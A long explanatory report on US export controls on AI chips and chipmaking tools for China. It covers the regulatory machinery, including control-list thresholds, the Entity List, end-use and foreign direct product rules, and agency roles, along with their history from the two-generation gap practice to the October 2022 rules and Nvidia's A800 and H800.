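# Consistency of US export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment

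## How AI chips and chipmaking tools are controlled, and what a consistent policy would look like

Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods to certain foreign buyers, or require the seller to get a government licence first. Since 2018 the United States has used them to limit China's access to advanced computing. One set of rules covers finished AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, and another covers chipmaking tools, the machines used in chip factories, or fabs. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers both.

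Chip controls and tool controls each affect what the other can achieve. A Chinese company that wants computing power can buy American or Chinese chips, and the supply of Chinese chips depends on which tools Chinese fabs can get. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee that Washington can withhold AI chips from China only as long as China cannot make them itself. McGuire worked on technology controls at the White House and the State Department and now argues for much tighter limits on tools, but the connection matters just as much to people who favor selling to China. Tools that reach Chinese fabs can shrink the market for American chips, and chips that reach Chinese AI companies ease the shortage that the tool limits create.

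### How an AI chip comes about

Most of the dispute concerns chips designed by two American companies, Nvidia and AMD. The main Chinese rival to these chips is Huawei's Ascend line. Chip designers use specialised software, much of it from American suppliers such as Cadence and Synopsys, so the United States can put pressure on Chinese designers as well as Chinese buyers. Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories (fabs) and send their designs to a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, which leads the world in the most advanced production. Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States compete with TSMC, and SMIC is the leading Chinese manufacturer.

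A wafer, a thin disk of silicon, moves through a fab between machines that add and remove material until it carries complete circuits. An advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of kinds of machine, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a short guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Deposition tools lay down films, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time. A lithography machine prints a pattern with light, etching tools cut along the pattern, and inspection tools look for faults. The cycle then repeats for the next layer. The industry labels each generation of the process, or node, in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer and denser chip. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns. Immersion machines, the best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) type, can still reach 7nm by printing a single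 layer in several passes, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. In November 2025, McGuire judged that 7nm was the most advanced node at which China could produce chips at scale.

The processor also needs memory that can keep up with it, so AI chips sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States lead in HBM, and Changxin Memory Technologies (CXMT) heads the Chinese effort to make it. TSMC or a specialist contractor then packages the chip by mounting processor and memory on a common base. Good packaging can partly make up for weak fabrication, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) warns that firms may get round the controls by grouping several older chips together.

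IAPS puts the cost of a new fab at $10 billion to $20 billion, and tools account for 70 to 80 percent of it. A single machine can cost $5 million to $10 million, and an EUV machine, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes, can cost nearly $400 million. According to McGuire, five companies hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market for these tools: ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American firms Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. Chinese toolmakers had 3.2 percent of the world market in 2023 and 14 percent of the Chinese market. McGuire estimates that a fab using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than 90nm chips, a generation that dates from 2004.

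Chipmaking tools also depend on servicing and components. McGuire argues that China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without visits from ASML's engineers. ASML and Tokyo Electron rely on some subsystems that only American firms make, and Chinese toolmakers buy components from Japan and the United States for the machines they hope will replace foreign ones. A chip adds computing power as soon as a data centre installs it, whereas a tool takes longer to show results but then produces chips for years if someone maintains it.

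### The rules in the order a seller meets them

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the President authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) explains that nearly everything of American origin is subject to these regulations. An etching machine that a California toolmaker sells to a fab in Shanghai is covered, for example, but that alone does not mean the sale needs a licence.

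The toolmaker first checks the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a number, a technical description and a reason for control. Advanced etching machines require a licence for the whole of China. Other machines, including many DUV lithography models, needed one only for certain Chinese fabs when McGuire testified. A chip designer checks entries 3A090 and 4A090, which cover advanced chips and related items, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight's guide to the newest chip rule. Whether a chip falls under these entries depends largely on its total processing performance, a measure of computing power.

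If the toolmaker needs a licence, the outcome depends on the review standard. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve, and some lawyers describe the standard as effectively a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application on its merits. BIS can therefore loosen a control substantially without changing the control list, as it did in January 2026 when it moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

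Controls also depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign organisations that BIS regards as a risk to US security or foreign policy, and a sale to one of them can need a licence even when the product is not on the control list. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025), some listed firms face licence denial for everything subject to the regulations, while others face narrower limits. One structural weakness is that the list has traditionally covered only the units it names, so a Chinese group can have one fab on the list and a sister fab off it. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the limits to any foreign firm in which listed organisations hold at least 50 percent (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Expands End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates*, 2025), but the government has suspended it until 10 January 2027.

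A sale can clear both lists and still need a licence because of what the buyer will do with the product. The main provision for tools is section 744.23 of the regulations, BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. Under the January 2025 version, a seller needs a licence for any item subject to the regulations, however ordinary, if the seller knows it will help make chips at a Chinese plant that produces advanced ones. A seller who does not know what the plant produces still needs a licence for chipmaking tools and related goods on the control list. Similar limits apply to parts for Chinese toolmakers. The rules for chip plants do not cover packaging plants unless their work raises the technology level of the chip.

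The section sets a presumption of denial for Chinese buyers, but review becomes case-by-case if a foreign machine that does the same job is not subject to the licence requirement. An American seller can therefore cite an uncontrolled Japanese equivalent as grounds for case-by-case review.

BIS has also applied end-use rules to chips. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) requires licences for chips going to data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. It uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where older rules use "AI", because an executive order changed the official term.

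Section 744.23 also lets a designated BIS official notify a single company that a particular sale to a particular user needs a licence. The notice can be oral if a written one follows within two working days. These notices take effect quickly and competitors may never see them, so published rules do not always show what a given firm can sell.

Validated end-user status eases controls by letting an approved facility receive specified goods without a separate licence for each shipment. This suits a foreign-owned fab in China that needs a steady flow of parts, but Chinese firms have also held the status. The Congressional Research Service reports that AMEC, a leading Chinese toolmaker, kept it until December 2024, more than two years after the US government set out to hold back Chinese toolmaking.

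The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign product is covered if it comes directly from specified American technology or software, or from a plant whose essential equipment does. TSMC's fabs use American machines, so an advanced AI chip made in Taiwan needs a US licence to go to China, whoever designed it. In December 2024, BIS added versions of the rule for chipmaking tools (BIS 2024). McGuire describes these as nearly impossible to design around, since every modern tool contains a chip and American equipment is used in making every chip. But they exempt products from 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. US controls on chips therefore apply almost worldwide, while controls on the most important foreign tools depend on what the Dutch and Japanese governments agree to.

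### Who decides

On paper, four departments share responsibility for export licences. BIS receives the application, and State, Defense and Energy may review it. According to Fergusson and colleagues, a reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and silence counts as no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of a working committee, whom the Commerce Secretary selects, decides. A dissenting department can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to the cabinet secretaries, and finally to the President, who has no deadline.

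The same four departments vote on individual firms. Commerce chairs the committee and the Treasury advises without a vote, according to BIS's *End-User Review Committee (ERC)*. BIS explains that adding a firm to the Entity List takes a majority, while removing one or changing its entry takes unanimity. Validated end-user status works the other way, requiring unanimity to grant and a majority to withdraw, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *End-User Review Committee Procedures*. Both procedures make it easier to tighten controls than to loosen them. They do not cover changes to control-list thresholds or review standards, which BIS makes by issuing a rule.

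The White House can act through BIS. President Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, and the BIS rule followed in January. In its press release for the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's security staff. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, interprets the phrase as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. That reading is plausible because agencies do not usually disclaim authorship of their own regulations, though the phrase alone does not prove it.

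Congress delegated its power over exports in the 2018 Act and can take some of it back by statute. It has already banned fees in connection with export licences, and the Constitution separately forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2026 that it is debatable whether the 25 percent tariff that accompanied the H200 decision complies with the ban on fees.

### Four possible policies

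Washington can sell or deny China AI chips, and sell or deny it the tools to make them, which gives four possible policies. "Sell" and "deny" are shorthand, since the United States has always sold China some chips and some tools. Which policy applied on a given date depends on whether the United States allowed sales of the best American chip that Chinese firms would buy, and of the tools that could produce a rival to it.

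| Policy towards China | Aim that would justify it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Deny chips and tools | The largest possible lead in AI computing | China cannot soon replace the tools, and allies do not fill the orders |
| Sell chips, deny tools | Chinese dependence on US chips | Chinese buyers keep choosing the US chip over a domestic one |
| Deny chips, sell tools | A lead that need last only a few years, with toolmakers' revenue intact | Chinese fabs catch up too late to matter |
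| Sell both | Revenue and bargaining value, or a fixed gap if the newest generation stays off the market | The income or concessions are worth more than the capability sold |

McGuire recalls that in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected the old practice of staying "a couple of generations ahead" in favour of "as large of a lead as possible". Maintaining a fixed gap requires raising the export threshold as American products improve. Otherwise the gap grows, even if no one has decided to widen it.

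Selling China chips while denying it chipmaking tools rests on a judgement about how Chinese buyers will respond, and the Congressional Research Service's 2025 report describes the disagreement over it. Some advocates of sales expect them to make China more reliant on American firms. Opponents reply that imported chips would fill the gaps in China's own advanced production, and Chinese policy already aims at self-reliance regardless of US policy.

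The reverse policy, denying chips while selling tools, is the hardest to defend over the long term, because Chinese fabs eventually use the tools to make substitutes for the chips. It makes sense only to someone who thinks the contest in AI will be settled before then. A government can also adopt it unintentionally by writing strict rules for chips and leaving gaps in the rules for tools.

Bargaining value doesn't fit a single row, because a government that holds controls to trade them away may deny China both chips and tools one month and sell it one of them the next in return for something. Former officials quoted by the Congressional Research Service object that such deals turn security decisions into trade concessions. Mixed motives are not new in export control, though. The Export Control Act of 1949 listed the domestic economy, foreign policy and national security as reasons for control,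 as Fergusson and colleagues recount. A bargaining policy can be consistent on its own terms if officials present it as bargaining and China gives something in return for what it gets.

### Four tests of consistency

A reader can use the grid to check whether the chip rules and the tool rules serve one aim at a given date, by finding the row that fits the rules in force and comparing its aim with the one officials give. Selling advanced chips while tightening tool limits is consistent if the stated aim is dependence, but not if the same officials claim to seek the largest possible lead.

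A consistent policy also keeps the same aim over time. Its rules can change in response to new evidence, and refusing to change them can itself be inconsistent. In 2023 BIS widened its chip limits after Nvidia had designed products for China that fell just below the old ones, which changed the rule but not its purpose. In July 2025 BIS dropped licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. The magnets had no bearing on what China could do with the software, so the change is evidence against a security aim, though it fits a bargaining one. To judge each reversal, it helps to know whether officials could point to something new about Chinese capability, smuggling or foreign competition.

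Licensing decisions also have to match the rule, because generous approvals can undo a ban and conditions that no buyer will accept can block sales the rule permits. Outsiders often learn only afterwards whether sales were allowed in practice. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that a House committee released data in November 2026 on chip licences approved between December 2025 and May 2026. Licence conditions are also hard to verify because, according to IAPS, BIS needs the Chinese authorities' permission to inspect sites in China.

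Whether allied rules match is mainly a question about tools, given the exemption for 33 countries. The main forum for multilateral controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, offers little help, because it works by consensus and Russia is a member. McGuire compared American and allied limits on four points in November 2025. The lists of tools barred from the whole of China were aligned, and both left out certain DUV machines. On the other points the rules diverged:

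- The United States blocked all its tools from advanced Chinese fabs, while allies blocked only some.
- American staff could not service equipment at those fabs, while allied firms kept engineers on site, including at SMIC and Huawei.
- Most Chinese toolmakers could not buy American components but could buy Japanese ones.

When allies' controls are looser than US ones, American firms lose sales and China can still buy the product. The mismatch also affects US licensing, which has an exception for comparable foreign machines. The April 2026 committee text of the MATCH Act, a bill to press allies to match US controls, gives the US government the task of aligning controls with allies, both to close gaps and to put American and foreign toolmakers on an equal footing (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

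## Before October 2022: limits on single companies and a fixed technology gap

For years US officials tried to keep Chinese chipmaking a set distance behind the rest of the world. In March 2001 a Commerce under secretary and a Defense Department official told staff of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that the government used export controls to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the commercial state of the art. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) pointed out that the regulations mentioned no such gap. Commerce, Defense and State all denied that maintaining one was US policy. Commerce then conceded in its detailed comments that it limited certain tool exports to two generations behind, although it had let American companies send better machines to Chinese plants they wholly owned.

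Officials applied the practice to tools one licence at a time. A typical licence limited how small the features on the buyer's chips could be, what kinds of chip the buyer could make and who could purchase them. US officials in China had not inspected any chipmaking tools for compliance in the five years before GAO's review, partly because the Chinese government set the inspection schedule. The government in Washington also refused few licences, denying 0.4 percent of tool applications by value between fiscal years 1997 and 2000. Meanwhile, the gap had shrunk from between seven and ten years in 1986 to two years or less, and the best Chinese fabs were only about one generation behind, so the practice was not maintaining the gap it was meant to keep.

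The government controlled processor exports by speed. Computers above a certain number of operations per second needed a licence for China, and presidents periodically raised the number as technology advanced, according to a separate GAO (2002) report. Jake Sullivan rejected this "sliding scale" in a September 2022 speech quoted in *A Seismic Shift*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank.

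### Foreign rivals and lost sales

American toolmakers' main complaint barely changed in twenty years. They said that if Washington refused a licence, the Chinese customer would buy the machine from someone else. They gave GAO six examples, and its staff could verify two. In 1998 Commerce stopped Emcore of New Jersey from selling a deposition machine to an institute in Hebei, which later bought a similar one from Aixtron of Germany. In 2001 SMIC cancelled an order with ETEC of California for a machine that makes masks (the stencils used in lithography) because the licence was taking too long, and bought one from Micronic of Sweden. Commerce later let ETEC sell SMIC a more advanced model.

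Each of these sales was worth a few million dollars at most, and GAO found that denials had not done the industry major economic harm. A stronger argument against unilateral controls than lost revenue was that no other member of the Wassenaar Arrangement worried about China acquiring chipmaking tools. State replied that licensing officers already took foreign suppliers into account. Commerce added that no company had asked for a formal study of foreign availability. Companies said they had stopped asking because the last study, finished in 1987, took years and was out of date when it appeared.

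Officials later accepted the industry's view for at least one important type of tool. According to the newsletter essay *The Debate Over Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment to China*, BIS found in 2015 that Chinese buyers could get comparable plasma etching machines elsewhere. BIS took the machines off the control list the next year. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020) uses licensing records to show how little control remained. In 2018 companies filed seven applications to export chipmaking tools to China, and the government approved all seven. American tool exports to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019.

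The lithography rule left out machines that can make advanced chips. It covered equipment able to print features of 45nm or less, calculated as 0.35 times the wavelength of the light, divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the lens gathers. The best immersion DUV machines use 193nm light and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives 50nm, so they needed no licence under this entry. But the formula assumes a single pass, and fabs use several passes to make 7nm chips with these machines.

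In 2018, BIS asked for comments on possible new controls on emerging technologies. Lam Research listed competitors for every type of product it sold, and argued that restricting only American firms would not stop foreign companies from developing comparable tools. Others in the industry warned that lost Chinese revenue would mean less research, that firms might move production abroad to escape the rules, and that Beijing would subsidise its own toolmakers. BIS has never really disputed Lam's point. *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024), BIS's defence of its licensing record, notes that Congress has required the government to consider foreign availability since 1969, and that restricting a good alone "may have little strategic value" if buyers can get it abroad. To make tool controls work, officials had to persuade foreign suppliers to cooperate or find a legal way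 to compel them.

### Fujian Jinhua and the EUV machine

Fujian Jinhua, a memory company, was the first Chinese chipmaker to lose access to American tools, when BIS put it on the Entity List on 30 October 2018. Micron had accused it of stealing trade secrets. The Commerce Department (2018) argued that Jinhua's new capacity, probably built on American technology, threatened the survival of US firms that supply memory for military systems. Trade experts cited in the news report *U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua* thought this might be the first time Washington had used the list to protect an American company's business. The two-generation gap was not part of the official reasoning.

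Applied Materials' staff left Jinhua on the day of the announcement, while the company was still installing equipment in its new $6 billion plant. Engineers from KLA, Lam and ASML soon followed, and Jinhua halted operations in 2019. The foreign rivals did not step in this time. Executives at several Japanese toolmakers, including Tokyo Electron, said they would not sell to Chinese firms on the list, out of fairness to American competitors and for fear of a US backlash. Khan suggests that ASML may have left because its lithography machines are of little use without American deposition, etching and inspection tools. This restraint counts against the toolmakers' argument, but it was voluntary and concerned one young company. Allied firms were much less willing to give up SMIC and stayed at its fabs.

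Blocking the sale of an EUV machine to China required the Dutch government to act. In 2018 it licensed ASML to sell one, priced at $150 million, to a Chinese customer that Khan identifies as SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes how Washington tried to stop the sale. US rules covered a foreign-made machine only if American parts made up more than 25 percent of its value. Commerce audited the EUV machine and found that it fell below this threshold, so US officials tried to persuade the Dutch instead. They held at least four rounds of talks, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and in July 2019 the White House gave Rutte an intelligence report on what China could do with the technology. The export licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

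ASML still expected its Chinese sales to rise in 2020, because it could go on shipping older machines. In that sense the refusal fitted the old practice of selling China equipment that was no longer the best. But the ban on EUV machines did not loosen as the technology advanced. As TSMC and its rivals moved to nodes that depend on EUV, Chinese fabs stayed where they were, and the gap grew without any official announcing a new policy. McGuire attributes China's failure to get beyond 7nm to the lack of EUV machines.

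### Cutting Huawei off from TSMC

BIS added Huawei, the telecoms company that also designs the Ascend chips, to the Entity List in May 2019, with a presumption of denial for license applications. American design-software firms such as Synopsys stopped sending it updates. But the listing covered only goods already subject to US rules, and many chips made abroad were not, so chip companies kept supplying Huawei from foreign plants. Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, which met about a fifth of Huawei's chip needs, could still have its designs made at TSMC.

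In May 2020 BIS closed that route by rewriting the foreign direct product rule for Huawei. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *US Commerce Department Issues New Export Restrictions Targeting Huawei*, a chip made abroad needed a licence to go to Huawei if its design came from Huawei's software or technology and the fab relied on American equipment, as TSMC's fabs do. The rule therefore covered every HiSilicon design made at TSMC. Chips already in production on 15 May could ship without a licence until 14 September.

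That still left out chips that other companies had designed. In August BIS extended the restrictions to those chips, and the Commerce Department added another 38 Huawei affiliates to the list. In October Khan wrote that the rules now kept Huawei from buying chips from any fab in the world that used American tools, and that the company might run out of chips.

This use of the rule made the toolmakers' old complaint more serious, because if foreign rivals replaced American tools in those fabs, the United States would lose control over the chips made there as well as the tool sales.

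### SMIC and the word "uniquely"

With TSMC closed to it, Huawei would have to turn to Chinese fabs, and SMIC was the best of them. The United States had treated SMIC as a trusted customer, giving it validated end-user status in 2007 and withdrawing it in 2016 at the company's own request. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) had warned that the validated end-user programme might not ensure that Chinese fabs used the equipment as intended. In September 2020 the government told American toolmakers that they needed a licence to sell to SMIC because it supplied the Chinese military. Khan reads the military end-use rules as imposing a presumption of denial on these licence applications.

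BIS added SMIC to the Entity List on 18 December 2020. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said in a Commerce Department (2020) release that the step was meant to stop SMIC from using American technology to reach advanced nodes in support of China's military. The licence requirement now covered every item subject to US export rules, including the most ordinary supplies. But the review standard was looser than the one Khan describes for September. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) applied a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, including EUV technology, and BIS would review all other items case by case.

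Very few tools are uniquely required at 10nm. Immersion DUV machines also make older chips, so on a plain reading they fell outside the strict standard. EUV machines clearly fell inside it, but the Dutch were already withholding them. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist* noted that BIS did not specify which other items it had in mind. Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in a letter that the wording risked producing few or no restrictions (in the committee's *McCaul Demands Commerce's BIS Verify SMIC Is Not Violating U.S. Export Controls*).

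### What BIS approved

In October 2021 the committee published licensing data that McCaul had requested. The data cover 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021, the last weeks of the Trump administration and the first months of Biden's. The figures below come from a summary by the law firm Foley Hoag, *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*.

| Outcome | Huawei | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
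| Applications | 169 | 206 |
| Approved | 113 ($61.4 billion) | 188 ($41.9 billion) |
| Returned without action | 48 ($29.8 billion) | 17 ($1.2 billion) |
| Denied | 2 ($57.4 million) | 1 ($57.4 million) |

The Huawei outcomes add up to 163, which leaves six applications unaccounted for. The denials have almost the same value for both companies, so one denied application may have involved both.

BIS approved 301 licences worth about $103 billion in under six months for Huawei and SMIC, two companies it had officially judged a threat to national security. Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* reported BIS's objection that "an arbitrary snapshot in time" risked politicising the process. Some of BIS's defence holds up. Companies tend to apply only for licences they expect to get. A licence usually lasts four years, and many exporters never use the full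 amount, so $103 billion is an upper limit on exports. The Huawei figures also include foreign goods that had never needed a US licence before August 2020, and BIS later said the approvals included office furniture and exercise equipment. In all of 2021, BIS approved $222 billion in applications involving listed Chinese parties, and denied, revoked or returned $337 billion.

The rest of BIS's defence was, in effect, that the rules were looser than they looked. BIS said it was following a policy, set under Trump and continued under Biden, that was more lenient towards some exports: telecoms items below the 5G level for Huawei, and items for making chips above 10nm for SMIC, according to Barnes Richardson's *BIS Has Approved $100 Billion Worth of Huawei and SMIC Export Licenses* (2021). When McCaul, by then the committee's chairman, cited further figures, BIS (2023) repeated that the policies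 for some well-known firms were "not simply presumptions of denial". The SMIC approvals were therefore consistent with the text of the rule, but the text was weaker than what Ross had promised. The Huawei approvals conflicted more directly with the rule, since Huawei's entry carried a presumption of denial for most items, yet two-thirds of applications succeeded. In both cases officials had gone back to the fixed gap, licensing technology below a set level and withholding anything more advanced.

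### AI chips stayed on sale

None of these measures limited which AI chips most Chinese companies could buy. In October 2020, Khan found that the control list did not cover graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. He could not tell whether it covered chips custom-built for AI. BIS did not impose countrywide limits on advanced AI chips until October 2022.

Before October 2022, Washington restricted processors only for particular buyers. In 2015 BIS added several Chinese supercomputing centres to its Entity List, which cut them off from Intel's Xeon processors. They then used a Chinese processor, the SW26010, to build Sunway TaihuLight, the world's most powerful computer from 2016 to 2018. In 2019 BIS added Sugon, a supercomputer developer, to the list, and AMD had to leave a joint venture with it. Chinese internet companies that were not on any list could order the best American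 AI chips without a licence, and unlisted Chinese fabs could order most of the tools they wanted.

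## October 2022 to October 2023: one aim for chips and tools

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan told a technology summit that the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. In the White House text of the speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he argues that a few technologies matter far more than the rest because progress in them speeds up progress elsewhere. He named computing first, and wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips because they are "foundational". He also argued that export controls could wear down what an adversary already had as well as keep new technology from it, citing that year's sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced its military to use chips from dishwashers.

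Sullivan did not mention chipmaking tools, but his aim requires controlling them, since a ban on chip sales works only until Chinese fabs catch up. The rules of 7 October 2022 covered both chips and tools. BIS argued in the preamble to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China's ability to make advanced chips at home would itself be against US security interests. CSIS makes the link more directly in *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, saying the tool limits were meant to stop China from making substitutes for the AI chips it could no longer buy.

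BIS justified the rules more narrowly than Sullivan had, citing nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, faster military decisions and mass surveillance. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS connected the two arguments, replying to a commenter that Sullivan's speech was an example of the administration previewing its policy and that the October 2022 controls were consistent with it. Chips and tools now had a shared aim that officials would defend in public, which the old two-generation practice had lacked.

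BIS put the rules into force before it asked for comments. According to its press release, the tool limits took effect immediately, the limits on Americans' work on 12 October, and the chip and supercomputer limits on 21 October. BIS later said that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

### What counted as an advanced chip

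The new control-list entry, 3A090, covered only chips that could both exchange data with chips other than memory at 600 gigabytes a second or more and reach a processing score of at least 4,800. The score was the number of operations the chip could perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processed. A chip that performed 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, scored 4,800.

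Exporters complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning in the industry. In 2023 BIS renamed the score total processing performance (TPP) and fixed the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Data sheets count this as two operations, so the formula doubles MacTOPS.

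Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, can perform 156 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. Its TPP is the same on 8-bit numbers, because it performs twice as many steps on numbers half as long. Nvidia also advertises double the speed for sparse matrices, in which many entries are zero, but the rule counts only dense ones. The A100's links to other A100s carry 600 gigabytes a second. The chip only just met both limits, which suggests that BIS set them with this chip in mind. The newer H100 has a TPP of almost 16,000.

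Link speed mattered because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging partial results. Slow links leave fast processors idle. But the rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so a designer could avoid it by staying below either one.

BIS also required a licence for chips below these limits, even ordinary processors, if the seller knew they were for building, running or repairing a Chinese supercomputer. Applications faced a presumption of denial. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations a second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 10,300 A100s would reach the 64-bit threshold. One commenter objected that the rule could stop the sale of a standard laptop to somebody who used it with a supercomputer. BIS replied that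 its definition was clear enough.

The October rule also tightened the limits on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including Sugon, several national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek. BIS applied a version of the foreign direct product rule to these buyers because many supercomputer parts that rely on American technology are made outside the United States.

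### Limits on fabs, tools and American engineers

The broadest tool control depended on what a Chinese fab produced. BIS treated a fab as advanced if it made any of the following:

- logic chips, such as processors, at the 16/14nm node or below, or with transistors that are not flat ("non-planar");
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated features) of 18nm or less;
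- NAND, the memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

These levels decided which fabs came under the new end-use rule, section 744.23, which requires a licence even for ordinary products. BIS based the rule on the fab instead of the machine, which corrected the main fault in SMIC's 2020 listing, the words "uniquely required". Industry sources told CSIS that fabs can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of their equipment when they move between neighbouring nodes, so a machine used at an advanced node may not be unique to it.

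Only a short list of tools needed a licence for any destination in China. The new entry, 3B090, covered eleven kinds of deposition equipment, many of them for laying down the cobalt and tungsten that connect transistors. It included no lithography or etching machines. BIS explained in 2023 that it had chosen "gateway items" that Chinese firms needed but could not make. For most other tools, the control's effectiveness depended on how much the seller knew about activity in the customer's fab.

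The third part of the tool policy required American companies, citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before shipping equipment to an advanced Chinese fab, servicing it there or arranging its delivery, even if the equipment was foreign and otherwise outside US rules. BIS relied on the government's legal power to control Americans' support for foreign weapons of mass destruction. It declared that work for these fabs could amount to such support, since advanced chips help model nuclear explosions and missile flights.

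The limits on Americans gave Washington some control over foreign toolmakers, but employers could avoid them by assigning other staff. One commenter made this point to BIS, and another warned that some engineers might give up US nationality to keep working in China, which BIS said it "highly discourages". In 2023 BIS exempted administrative and clerical work from the limits. CSIS's industry sources said that SMIC kept receiving substantial foreign technical advice after October 2022, but only from non-Americans.

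According to CSIS, the administration hoped to push Chinese chipmaking back to a level before 14nm. Without spare parts, software updates and maintenance, existing advanced production lines would have to close or switch to older chips. This goal went beyond slowing China down, and it matched the lesson Sullivan had drawn from Russia.

### Korean and Taiwanese fabs in China

Some of the most advanced fabs in China belonged to companies from countries friendly to the United States. Samsung made NAND in Xi'an, SK Hynix made DRAM in Wuxi, and TSMC made logic chips in Nanjing. The October 2022 rule was more lenient towards these companies than towards Chinese ones. If a fab's owner had its headquarters in the United States or in one of two groups of favoured countries, which include South Korea and Taiwan, BIS would review licence applications case by case, considering the technology level, the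 customers and the owner's compliance plans.

Foreign chipmakers with plants in China wanted more certainty about their supply of American equipment, because a fab constantly needs new tools and parts. SK Hynix announced on 12 October 2022 that the Commerce Department had authorised it to receive equipment for its Chinese plants for a year without separate licences, and Samsung and TSMC obtained similar authorisations. The South Korean government then lobbied for a lasting arrangement, and in October 2023 its presidential office announced that Samsung and SK Hynix could receive American tools indefinitely. The permission took the form of validated end-user status, which BIS moved to withdraw in 2025.

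These exemptions are compatible with Sullivan's aim if the lead that matters is over Chinese companies. A Korean fab in China does not directly add to SMIC's output, and cutting it off would have hurt an ally whose help Washington needed. But the exemptions left advanced equipment, and Chinese engineers trained to run it, inside China. BIS could control who used the tools only by setting conditions on their owners.

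### The A800 and H800

Nvidia soon had products for China that the chip rule did not cover. The A800 was an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. Its TPP of 4,992 was still above the processing limit, but its transfer speed was now below the rule's other threshold, so it needed no licence under 3A090. The H800 was likewise an H100 with the same processing power and slower links.

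Slower links hurt Chinese customers less than US officials presumably intended. CSIS reports a penalty of 10 to 30 percent when training large models. Chinese cloud companies could partly make up for this by using more chips, and demand for both products was high. Chinese buyers also had years of software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which made switching away from Nvidia expensive. The brokerage Fubon Securities estimated that Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China in 2022.

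For a year, the chip rule fell well short of its aim. The United States was denying China many chipmaking tools while selling it chips that could do nearly the same work as the best American ones. In 2023, BIS said it had learned that chips outside the limits offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models, and it treated this as a fault to correct. It did not defend the sales as a deliberate compromise that kept Chinese developers on American hardware, although one could make that argument.

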